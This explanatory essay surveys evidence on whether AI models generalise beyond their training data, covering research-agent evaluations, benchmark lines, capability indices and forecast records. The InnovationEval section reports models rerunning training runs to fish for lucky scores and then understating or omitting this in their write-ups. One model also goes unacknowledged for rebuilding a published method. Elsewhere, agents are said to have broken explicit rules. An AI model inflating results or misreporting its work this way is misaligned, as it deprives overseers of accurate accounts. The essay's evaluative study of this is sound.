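Unpublished research is an unusually good source of held-out tasks, because its authors know the answers and a model can't. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind, called shadow evaluations, based on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Each paper's authors wrote down its main research question, and frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer it and write their own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

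The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors unambiguously rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes what they found after reading the agents' logs for more than a hundred hours.

| Failure | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Poor judgement of what makes research publishable | Dropped ideas that the reviewers found impressive, on the strength of low-quality or artificial data |
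| Uncreative responses to problems | Added caveats when AI reviewers pointed out flaws, and carried on in the same direction |
| Ineffective backtracking | Gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards |
| Poor awareness of resources | Stopped with over half the budget for model use unspent and hours to go |
| Drift from instructions | Broke explicit rules about time for exploration, frequency of reviews and length of the paper |

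None of these failures comes from not knowing the papers' subjects. The last two look more like the trouble managing time and resources that others have seen on long tasks of any kind. A six-day project may be far outside the training distribution in length even if its subject is familiar, so a better harness or more practice on long projects could help a great deal. A reader commenting under the essay similarly argues that the test measures the agent's software as much as the model. Kirgis and colleagues partly answer this with a second model and a second harness, which produced the same failures.

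The experiment has no human control group. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so a competent researcher with six days might well have had a paper rejected too. Two papers are also a very small sample, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. In the essay, the team acknowledges this and its known position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed, and they still differ over whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck in an early line of thought and could not use criticism.

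Despite these weaknesses, the logs are better evidence than the verdicts, because readers don't need a large sample or an impartial reviewer to see that an agent used only half of a generous budget.

### Reinventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of research that depends less on reviewers' opinions. InnovationEval, another Epoch project, asks a model to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers published too recently for the model to have seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared each model's gain with the human one:

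share of the human gain = (new method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

If SDPO raised a test score from 40 to 60, for instance, a method that reached 43 would achieve 15% of the gain.

Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading. But it made training slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Even that part seems to be copied from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

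The models' own accounts were more flattering. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score 1.5 points above the typical run. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

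The 15% is weaker evidence of local skill than it first appears. A model without the human paper in its training data made almost no progress, but newer models, which had probably trained on the paper, also fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

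That last comparison is the cleanest because the model stays the same and only its knowledge of the answer changes. If Fable 5 had achieved 60% of the gain with the paper and none without it, one could attribute 60 points of its original shortfall to having to invent the method and the other 40 to difficulty carrying it out. Whatever the true split, some of the shortfall remained when the model had the paper, so the method's novelty can't have caused all of it.

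Models do much better at some other kinds of AI research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable 5 beat the best known time of 1.98 seconds in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 could improve on that time. Both this task and InnovationEval have a clear numerical target, so a likelier reason for the better result is that a fast program can come from many small adjustments of known kinds, whereas SDPO needed a new idea. The post's title also mentions specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, so the post raises the same concern as InnovationEval about trusting a model's results.

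OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol for real research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a rather vague prompt, and Sol had to find suitable training settings, choose the processors, start the training and check that it was running properly. Sol also scored 16 points above GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of AI research. These results fit Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents can do the engineering. They are weaker evidence of generalisation, because OpenAI has access to its internal tests even though the public does not.

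### Open problems that AI has solved

Models' success in mathematics and theoretical science is surprising if they are so poor at open-ended research. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 solving two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model met 65% of Epoch's requirements for ordinary work.

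Open problems are ideal held-out tasks in one respect, because nobody has the answers. But separate announcements of solutions are hard to weigh, because developers rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. A fixed list of problems would avoid this. If, hypothetically, mathematicians listed the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and AI solved 32 of them within six months, readers would also know that 68 remained unsolved.

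Models can't have memorised such solutions, but even that many could come from skill that stays close to the training data. Most new mathematics draws new consequences from known facts by known techniques. The solved problems may therefore lie within the training distribution in a broad sense, and models may solve them because they know more techniques than any one person and can try far more combinations. The same description would fit much of what human mathematicians do. If so, the proofs would be a poor guide to how models handle work that has no established techniques.

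A cruder version of this argument is that AI mainly finds counterexamples by searching through huge numbers of cases. The list could test that, if someone compared the share of counterexamples among the AI solutions with the share among earlier human ones. But the count alone could not separate broad skill from skilful recombination, because either could produce 32 solutions. The following evidence would do more:

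- **The methods in the proofs.** Mathematicians could trace each key step to the earlier literature. Techniques with no close precedent, especially ones that other people go on to use, would favour broad skill.
- **Neglected problems.** A ranking by mentions favours problems with a large literature, which is where local skill should do best. Problems that few papers discuss have defeated fewer people, so if anything they should be easier. If models nevertheless solve a smaller share of them, their skill probably depends on the literature.
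- **The pace from here.** In the made-up example, if each remaining problem had the same chance of falling in the next six months as the 100 had in the first six, about 22 of the 68 would fall. A much lower number would suggest that existing techniques could reach only a limited stock of problems. This is the weakest of these tests, because the remaining problems would probably be harder and the next models better.

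The most decisive experiment would be to train a model only on mathematics from before some important technique existed and see whether it invents the technique. InnovationEval uses this design, but only for a single method in machine learning. The mathematical version would cost far more because it requires training a new model from scratch and keeping all later texts out of its training data.

### Does progress reach tasks that are hard to check?

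In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that many people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it when they expect slow AI progress on work that needs taste or judgement. They expect this because practice is easiest to provide where a computer can check the answers. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

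His examples include a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research in which models score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and the testers compare their scores with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another measures taste in research by how much computing a model's experiments need to reach a given result. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

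Some of his evidence is about how much people use AI rather than what it can do. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, which implies that they earn less than half as much on average as other books (10/20 against 90/80). People may have chosen, edited and rewritten the text, so the sales show that AI is useful to authors but not that a model could write a successful book alone.

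Todd gives good evidence that progress is broad, but it may not show generalisation. He expects models to improve at tasks that are hard to check, both because skills carry over from tasks that are easier to check and because developers can train on the hard-to-check tasks with the usual methods, though more slowly. Only the first reason involves transfer. Training on everything would raise scores in every field even if nothing learned in one field helped in another.

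Suppose an analyst thinks improvement in every field has a probability of 0.9 if skills transfer widely and 0.7 if developers are adding practice in one field after another. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so seeing that improvement would raise the probability of wide transfer from 50% to only 56%. The benchmarks also make the second explanation more plausible, because once testers measure philosophical judgement by agreement with experts' scores, or taste by computing time, developers can use those measures in training.

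Tasks that developers have little reason to train models on can help tell the explanations apart. The gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, are the best example so far and favour transfer. Experiments in which models practised only one kind of problem gave mixed results, and the gains often depended on what the models had already seen in pretraining. A developer could settle the question for a field such as law by training two copies of a model, one with practice in law and the other with the same amount of practice on something else, then testing both on unpublished cases.

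Results on Epoch's own work are mixed. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than its predecessor did in October, which is very rapid progress on tasks that require a lot of judgement. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, even though it ranks higher on the capability index. The two rounds may have differed in their tasks or marking, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, a model can improve on benchmarks in general without improving at a particular employer's work.

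### Paid work and deployed systems

The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, compared with Epoch's 11 tasks, and they came from clients rather than benchmark designers. The projects are worth an average of $600 each and cover fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

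According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, or from six projects to about 39. Fable 5 achieved the higher rate, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%. A freelancer would match or beat an equally good one on only about half the projects if ties were rare, so 16.1% is closer to human level than it looks, though still far below it.

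A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues compares two results for an older model, GPT-5, which scored 57% to 58% on a set of cognitive tests and automated 1.7% of the freelance projects. The reader adds that 45.6% of the freelance failures were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or badly formed files. A model that produces a broken file may lack the skill to do the job, or may only lack a suitable program for saving it, so some of the gap between the two scores could come from the harness.

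Few direct comparisons of a model's test results with its later use exist, and most come from organisations that build or study AI. After Fable 5.1 passed Epoch's basic charting task, Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work, so in this small case a held-out test correctly predicted usefulness. Solving hard problems is a less reliable sign of usefulness. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks.

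Even two tests of professional work can favour different models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built GDPx with 14 specialised data companies, using 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. The same model came 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work. Both results can be right because the tests cover different work, but an employer that relied on either one could choose the wrong model for its own tasks. GDPx is even less useful to the town because it deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

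## Whether known scores predict scores on new tasks

Even if no benchmark resembles the town's work, the town might be able to predict a model's score on that work from its scores on other tests. This requires a stable relationship between the two sets of scores, so that a gain on one goes with a gain of known size on the other. The clearest examples come from image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories.

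### A line through old and new scores

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a second test of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results well:

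new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope helps to explain the drop, because each extra point on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Developers had tuned their models against the old test for years. If later models had adapted to its particular photographs as a result, gains on the old test would have brought smaller gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models regained almost all of their original accuracy.

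A straight line in percentages can't be right everywhere, since this one predicts a negative score for any model below 18% on the old test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore used the probit scale. To convert an accuracy to a probit, take a bell curve and find the point with that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the two ends, where scores have little room to move. The line is then

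probit(new) = a × probit(old) + b

For ImageNet, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this line to 50 neural networks and found a = 0.946 and b = −0.309. The table applies both lines to four of the models that Recht and colleagues tested.

| Model | Old test | New test | Straight line predicts | Probit line predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
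| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

The last row is the most impressive because the probit line predicts the Fisher vectors score to within a point, even though Fisher vectors are an older method that does not use a neural network of this kind.

In tests of over 3,000 trained models, Miller and colleagues found similar lines for several other kinds of shift, including satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. The relationship was much tighter than the mathematical bound of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest.

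Some shifts produced no such line. In one test, models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and imaged its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. In another test, on wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not. Frontier models also differ in their training data, so models from different developers may not share a line.

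### Distance above the line

Suppose the town has tried four older models on applications under the shared building code and on applications under its own code, with these invented results:

| Model | Shared code | Town's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 34% |
| B | 69% | 50% |
| C | 84% | 65% |
| D | 98% | 89% |

All four lie on the line with a = 0.8 and b = −0.4. A new model scores 93% under the shared code. Its probit is 1.48, so the line predicts a probit of 0.8 × 1.48 − 0.4 = 0.78 under the town's code, which converts back to a score of 78%. If the model scores 86% under the town's code, it is eight points above the line. Researchers call this difference the model's effective robustness. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is −8 points.

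The new model's score fell from 93% to 86%, a much smaller drop than the older models' results would lead one to expect. Effective robustness doesn't show why. The model may have learned more general methods, or its developer may have trained it on codes like the town's. Negative effective robustness is ambiguous too, because contamination of the shared-code test would raise the model's score on that test and so place the model below the line.

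A model whose scores fall exactly on the line may have either broad or local skill. Even if its skill is local, the two scores will rise together if better models cover more of both kinds of application. The town can then predict the model's score without knowing why the prediction works.

### Predicting without right answers

To draw its line, the town needed officers to work out the right decision on each of its own applications. Baek and colleagues found a way to avoid this by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. When accuracy on the old and new tests followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

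The town could therefore run several models on both sets of applications and count how often each pair agrees. Suppose pairs that agree on 84% of the shared-code applications agree on 65% of the town's, and pairs that agree on 69% of the shared-code applications agree on 50% of the town's. Those figures give the same line as before, so the town can use the new model's known score of 93% to get the same prediction of 78%, without an officer checking any local applications.

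On the image tests where agreement followed a line, this method predicted accuracy with an average error of two percentage points or less. It also gives some warning of failure, because users can check whether agreement follows a line without knowing the right answers. For the new hospital, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line. Baek and colleagues found that the match between the two lines holds only for neural networks, and they describe it as unintuitive.

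The method could mislead the town if all the models make the same mistake. If the models all measure buildings from the foot of the wall, as most codes require, they will agree about the town's applications and all be wrong. The officers should check at least a sample by hand.

In all of these experiments, the new test required the same kind of answer as the old one. The results are good evidence that scores can be predictable when the data come from a new source, but they don't show that a score on one kind of task predicts a score on another.

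### Does success on one shifted test carry over?

If a model has broad skill, one might expect it to be above the line on many shifted tests if it is above the line on one. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for this pattern in language models. They fine-tuned two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. They repeated the tests at several points during fine-tuning and calculated a surplus each time:

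surplus = score on the shifted test − score expected from the ordinary test

Suppose we predict from a model's ordinary score that it will get 80% on one shifted test and 70% on another. If it gets 84% and 73%, its surpluses are 4 and 3 percentage points. If models with a larger surplus on one test also tend to have a larger surplus on the other, the tests have something in common beyond ordinary performance.

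Boglioni and colleagues found no stable relationship between surpluses on different tests. Surpluses on two tests could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and the relationships were no stronger in larger models. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%.

The result gives good reason not to judge a model's generalisation by a single shifted test. It is weaker evidence against broad skill, because the surpluses come from comparing versions of the same model from one round of fine-tuning. Much of the difference between those versions may be random, and random differences would show no pattern even if some models were consistently better at handling unfamiliar data. The study also covers only one type of task and uses models that are small by today's standards.

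### When stronger models forecast worse

A model's general strength can even be a misleading guide to how well it will do a particular task. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had roughly 30 language models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly reverse. They ranked the models by Epoch AI's capability index and correlated that ranking with forecast quality. A correlation of +1 would mean that stronger models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

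The first test used games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game, played by AI opponents. The researchers stopped each game partway and asked the models to forecast figures such as a nation's treasury or population. The games were newly generated, so the models could not have seen them in training. The correlation was +0.67 for the nearest forecast date and −0.42 for the furthest.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. They also created series that grew linearly before a similar fall. Stronger models did worse on the epidemics and better on the linear series, so sudden falls alone do not explain the problem. The table gives the correlations for long-range forecasts, or for all ranges combined where the study pools them.

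| What the models forecast | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Strategy games | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a similar fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

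The influenza figure is too close to zero to indicate a relationship in either direction. Merrill and colleagues suggest that influenza does not grow explosively enough to cause the problem.

Each forecast gave five values for the outcome, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Stronger models were better at detecting the growth and raised their high values to match, but barely changed their low values. When the growth reversed, the high values were far too high.

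Whether this counted against them depended on the scoring rule. The correlations in the table use a rule that scores forecasts across the whole range of values. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the strategy games and scored the probabilities, the correlation was +0.45. The correlation also changed sign when they calculated yes-or-no probabilities from the original forecasts, so the question format did not cause the difference.

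A stronger model can score better on one kind of forecast and worse on another. Suppose an epidemic ends with 400 cases a week. A weaker model had given a 50% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and a stronger model had given 40%. Yes-or-no forecasts are usually scored by squared error, so the stronger model does better, with 0.16 against 0.25. But the weaker model's high value was 3,000 cases and the stronger model's was 100,000. The penalty for a high value that turns out too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 260 for the weaker model and 9,960 for the stronger one. A hospital that used the high value to decide how many beds to prepare would have been much better off with the weaker model.

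Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they reversed. A forecaster who gave continued growth a reasonable chance would look bad on these series even if that chance was right on average. The results for the measles seasons and strategy games are more persuasive because they were not selected this way. However, the correlations for both are uncertain, with 95% ranges from about −0.7 to almost zero.

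Lack of knowledge explains only part of the poor forecasts. In most of these tests the models saw only unlabelled numbers, and telling them the country and starting date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might halt the inflation, but it still forecast that the trend would continue, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

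The researchers set reasoning to a minimum in most tests outside the strategy games, which might have hurt the stronger models. But in the strategy games, the correlation was even more negative among models that did reason. The strongest models tested are behind today's frontier, so newer ones may have overcome the problem. Even so, the study shows that a model can score higher on benchmarks overall but do worse on a task they leave out.

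### What a capability index measures

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch's index. It gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, D, and another, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On a benchmark with α = 2 and D = 2, a model would score 50% if C = 2, 73% if C = 2.5, and 88% if C = 3. A program tries different values for all the models and benchmarks until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the researchers fix them by choosing one benchmark as a reference.

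Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

A single number per model fits these data quite well, with the formula explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But those scores also helped to set the numbers, so this does not test prediction on an unseen benchmark. In a stricter check, the researchers fitted the relationship between capability and METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. This is a success, although METR's software tasks resemble many of the benchmarks in the index.

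The main obstacle to predicting a model's score on an untested task is that the task's difficulty, D, and its α are unknown. If permit checking has α = 2, a model with C = 2.5 would score 73% if D is 2 but only 12% if D is 3.5. The index can help predict which of two models is more likely to do better, but the town needs some results on its own applications to predict the actual score.

A strong common factor also doesn't prove that models have a general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Benchmark scores could similarly rise together because newer models usually have more training of every kind. Comparing models of about the same overall strength removes much of this effect, and they then differ on individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming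 benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In Hong's test on Epoch's own work, two models that roughly tied on the index scored 17 points apart.

People write benchmarks for tasks that interest developers, and developers then work on those tasks. So a factor that these benchmarks share may be weaker or absent in tasks that have no benchmark.

### The record of dated forecasts

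Predicting next year's score on the same test is a different problem from predicting scores on new tasks. Forecasters usually do it by extending a trend, and some of their forecasts for specific dates are now old enough to check.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027 scenario: score on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by the end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75% that month | 10 points too high |
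| Greenblatt's fast scenario: time horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 times too long |
| Cotra's forecast of January 2026: time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably much too short |

The first row comes from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. The best score was about 64% when the AI 2027 scenario came out, so models had made about half of the predicted gain.

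The second row describes a possibility that ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found reasonably compelling, not a firm prediction. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours on METR's enlarged task collection, so the scenario's horizon was too long by a factor of only 2.3.

The third forecast had the opposite error and was too low. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. A steady climb from there to 24 hours by December would have reached about seven hours in February, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this estimate was very uncertain,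 so on its own it was compatible with her forecast. But she also considered how many very long tasks the model could do, and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

It may be impossible to say exactly how wrong Cotra's original forecast was. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even with its larger collection of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the uncertainty ranges by a further 14%. Cotra suspects that time horizons may stop making sense for projects that take weeks, because people can divide them into shorter tasks.

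Even a steady exponential trend can change pace. According to Greenblatt, time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 they were doubling about every 135 days. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and 6.5-fold at the newer one, so a forecast that extended the older trend through a year of faster growth would be about half the actual value. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's updated estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the type of training behind the speed-up takes a large share of computing budgets.

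A scenario can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. AI 2027 was too optimistic about SWE-bench. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) compared the scenario with METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. If METR is right about how much of this is due to AI, the speed-up has come five months earlier than in the scenario. The five-month figure is very uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

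### Messier work and other fields

These forecasts concern tests much like the ones that produced the trend. The evidence is less encouraging when people extend a trend to other work. Naam uses an estimate for September, based on the capability index, that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 177 times Google's figure, which implies that those figures are about 12 and nine minutes.

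A large ratio might only reflect differences in how tasks were chosen and timed. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. If that continues, progress on benchmark-like tasks is only partly carrying over to the company's everyday work.

Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks (0.80 / 0.85) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Models reach 94% reliability only on much shorter tasks, so even a few impossible tasks could make the reported horizon far too short.

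METR's checks outside its usual software tasks, on understanding videos and scoring philosophical arguments, also give reasons for caution. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

### How a trend can hold without transfer

An accurate forecast of benchmark scores is weak evidence that models generalise, because steadily adding training data for the tested fields can produce the same trend. Suppose a model starts at 20% on ten benchmarks in ten fields. Every three months, its developer adds training data for one field, which raises that score to 80% and leaves the others unchanged, so the average rises by six points. The average would rise at the same rate if each round of training instead improved a general skill and raised performance by six points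 in every field, including those that have no benchmark.

| Rounds of training | Average of ten benchmarks, either way | Untested field, separate practice | Untested field, general skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A forecaster who extended the average would be exactly right in both cases. But if the town's work is in the untested field, its results after ten rounds would differ by 60 points between the two cases.

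Real developers probably do some of both. An Epoch AI analysis found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, so Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not be general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers could also practise for METR's tasks without seeing them, because public descriptions reveal many of their topics.

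Benchmark scores that rise together are some evidence of a general skill, because separate practice for each benchmark would raise them one at a time. But they would also rise together if a developer added training data for every tested field at once. The first score on a new benchmark, before developers have had time to train for it, is more informative. If models' general skill were growing, first scores on equally difficult benchmarks should rise from year to year. However, designers usually choose questions that are hard for current models, which would keep first scores low however much the models had improved.

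## How to design a test of an extrapolation prediction

An extrapolation prediction is a claim about how well a model will do on tasks further from its training data than any it has attempted before. The first scores on a new test are the best evidence about such a prediction, but only if the testers could not have influenced the result, even unintentionally. Most of the work therefore comes before the model takes the test.

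In this invented example, several towns jointly test a model on 1,000 permit applications, which they divide into five bands of 200 according to the building code that applies.

| Band | Building code |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A code that hundreds of towns share |
| 2 | One town's own published code |
| 3 | Real rules, in combinations that no town uses |
| 4 | An invented code with new rules about familiar things, such as height |
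| 5 | An invented code about things that no real code regulates, such as which birds a roof attracts |

Each band has 20 applications for each of ten kinds of project, from garages to hospitals.

### Eight steps

1. State the claim and a rival. The claim here is that the model's success rate falls by ten percentage points per band. The rival is that it stays level up to band 3 and then collapses. "The model will do worse under unfamiliar codes" would not be worth testing, because both sides expect it.
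2. Choose a measure of distance before seeing any results. Otherwise the testers could put whatever the model failed into the distant bands and produce any curve they liked.
3. Write or commission private tasks, since the model may have trained on anything public. The writers should not draft them with a commercial chatbot, which would send the tasks to a developer.
4. Match difficulty using people. Officers who know none of the codes attempt a sample from each band, and the towns replace tasks until the officers score about 80% in all five. A second group then checks the match, because a task may look easy only because the first group was lucky with it.
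5. Fix the model, harness, budget and scoring rule. Each can change the score a lot, as the harness did on ARC-AGI-3.
6. Record the forecasts, as a probability of success for each band. People who write nothing down tend to remember having expected whatever happened.
7. Run the test once. The plan may include several attempts at each task, but repeating the whole test after a disappointing score and keeping the better result would bias it upwards.
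8. Publish the result whatever it is, including the forecasts that failed. If towns published only successes, readers would overestimate the model.

A useful rival prediction is hard to find. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how well 413 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The questions tested forecasting skill but gave little help in deciding which group was right about 2030.

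Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a similar procedure called a prediction evaluation. A forecaster sees a model's results on some initial tests and predicts its results on others, in a monitored setting where the forecaster can't run them. A control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, makes the same predictions. A forecaster who does no better than the control group probably understands the model poorly. Chan raises the objection that testers could skip the predictions and run more tests. That is often a better use of money, but nobody can test every situation a model will encounter, and a record of good predictions is a reason to trust forecasts about the untested ones.

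### Four ways to measure distance

The cheapest measure of distance uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's content. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) finds the 100 training items nearest to a test item and averages their distances:

distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average distance from a test item to the training items can hide a near-copy. If one training item is a near-copy at a distance of 0.05 and the other 99 are at 0.50, the average is 0.4955, almost the same as the 0.50 without the copy.

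Training on similar texts also doesn't always help a model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 15% to 40% of the pairs they checked with a similarity above 0.8 were not semantic duplicates. Fine-tuning a model on the texts most similar to a set of logic grids lowered its accuracy from 37% to 23%. For a closed model, outsiders can only measure the distance to some open collection of text, not to the model's own training data.

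Experts can rate how unusual each task is, and they will notice when an odd-looking application needs only a standard rule. But they judge by their own experience. An officer may find a rule about birds strange even though the training data include hundreds of pages on bird-proof roofs, and may find a local form ordinary even though it has never been online. Replacing the experts with a language model may not help. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how hard questions were. On four of five large benchmarks, its ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. There is no obvious reason why a model would be better at rating a task's distance from its own training data than at rating difficulty.

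Dates are easy to check, but a task written after the developer finished collecting training data may still closely resemble older ones, as new olympiad papers do. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also cites research finding that developers' stated cutoff dates can differ from the real ones.

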